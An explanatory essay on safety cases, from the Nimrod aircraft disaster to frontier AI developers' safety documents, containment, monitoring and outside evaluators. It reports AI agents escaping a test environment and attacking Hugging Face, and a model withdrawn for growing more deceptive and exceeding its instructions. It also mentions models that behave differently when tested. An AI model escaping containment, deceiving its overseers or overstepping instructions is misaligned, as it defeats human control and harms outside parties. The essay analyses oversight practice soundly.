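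Safety cases can fail badly. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. According to Rushby, an independent review found that safety case worthless.

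The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published that review in 2009. He found that BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to check the work independently, had not read the reports properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people involved had treated the work as a formality because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying. But engineers had added the equipment for refuelling in the air after the aircraft entered service, so its earlier record was little evidence of the danger that equipment created.

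The Nimrod case suggests that safety cases depend on culture at least as much as standards do. A company that wants to reach a particular conclusion can write a persuasive argument for it, and there may be no common list of evidence to show what is missing. UL 4600 is meant to avoid this problem by listing subjects that every safety case for a driverless car must cover.

### AI developers adopt the idea

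Researchers began applying safety cases to the most capable general-purpose AI models in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described several arguments a developer might use. The simplest is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, which the developer can support with tests. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue that safeguards would stop it from causing one, or that it wouldn't try. Opacity matters most for the claim that it wouldn't try, because a model could behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

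*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes one developer's promise of an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Companies could change such promises, which concerned future models.

The idea of safety cases for AI became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

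The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main recommendations. Developers should:

- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment;
- track how often models recognise that they are being tested;
- attack their own containment systems to find gaps;
- store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them;
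- monitor agents live and pause a run automatically if one does something dangerous.

These precautions are sensible, and unalterable records would help investigators a great deal. But the list looks more like the start of a standard than a safety case, because it describes good practices but includes no argument that together they make a particular run safe enough. The proposal also doesn't cover what happens when employees or customers use the finished model.

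By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This containment resembles the hardware protection on the Therac-25, except that the Therac-25's software never searched for a way around it.

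The older industries' reliance on operating experience will be harder to borrow. Haddon-Cave criticised people for trusting 30 years of flights too much, whereas OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor. It cancelled the release because the model had become more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the September proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

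*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsiders AI safety cases in light of how older industries have used safety cases. A safety case covers only a particular use, but a general-purpose model has a huge range of uses, so its developer must either restrict what the model does or make a much broader argument.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to check part of its work, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims are specific enough for someone to refute, unlike most of the Nimrod's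 safety case.

The assessors' independence has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The blogger thinks the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

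Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It could give AI safety cases some of the shared scrutiny that Rushby values in aviation's standards, especially if outsiders can attend its meetings.
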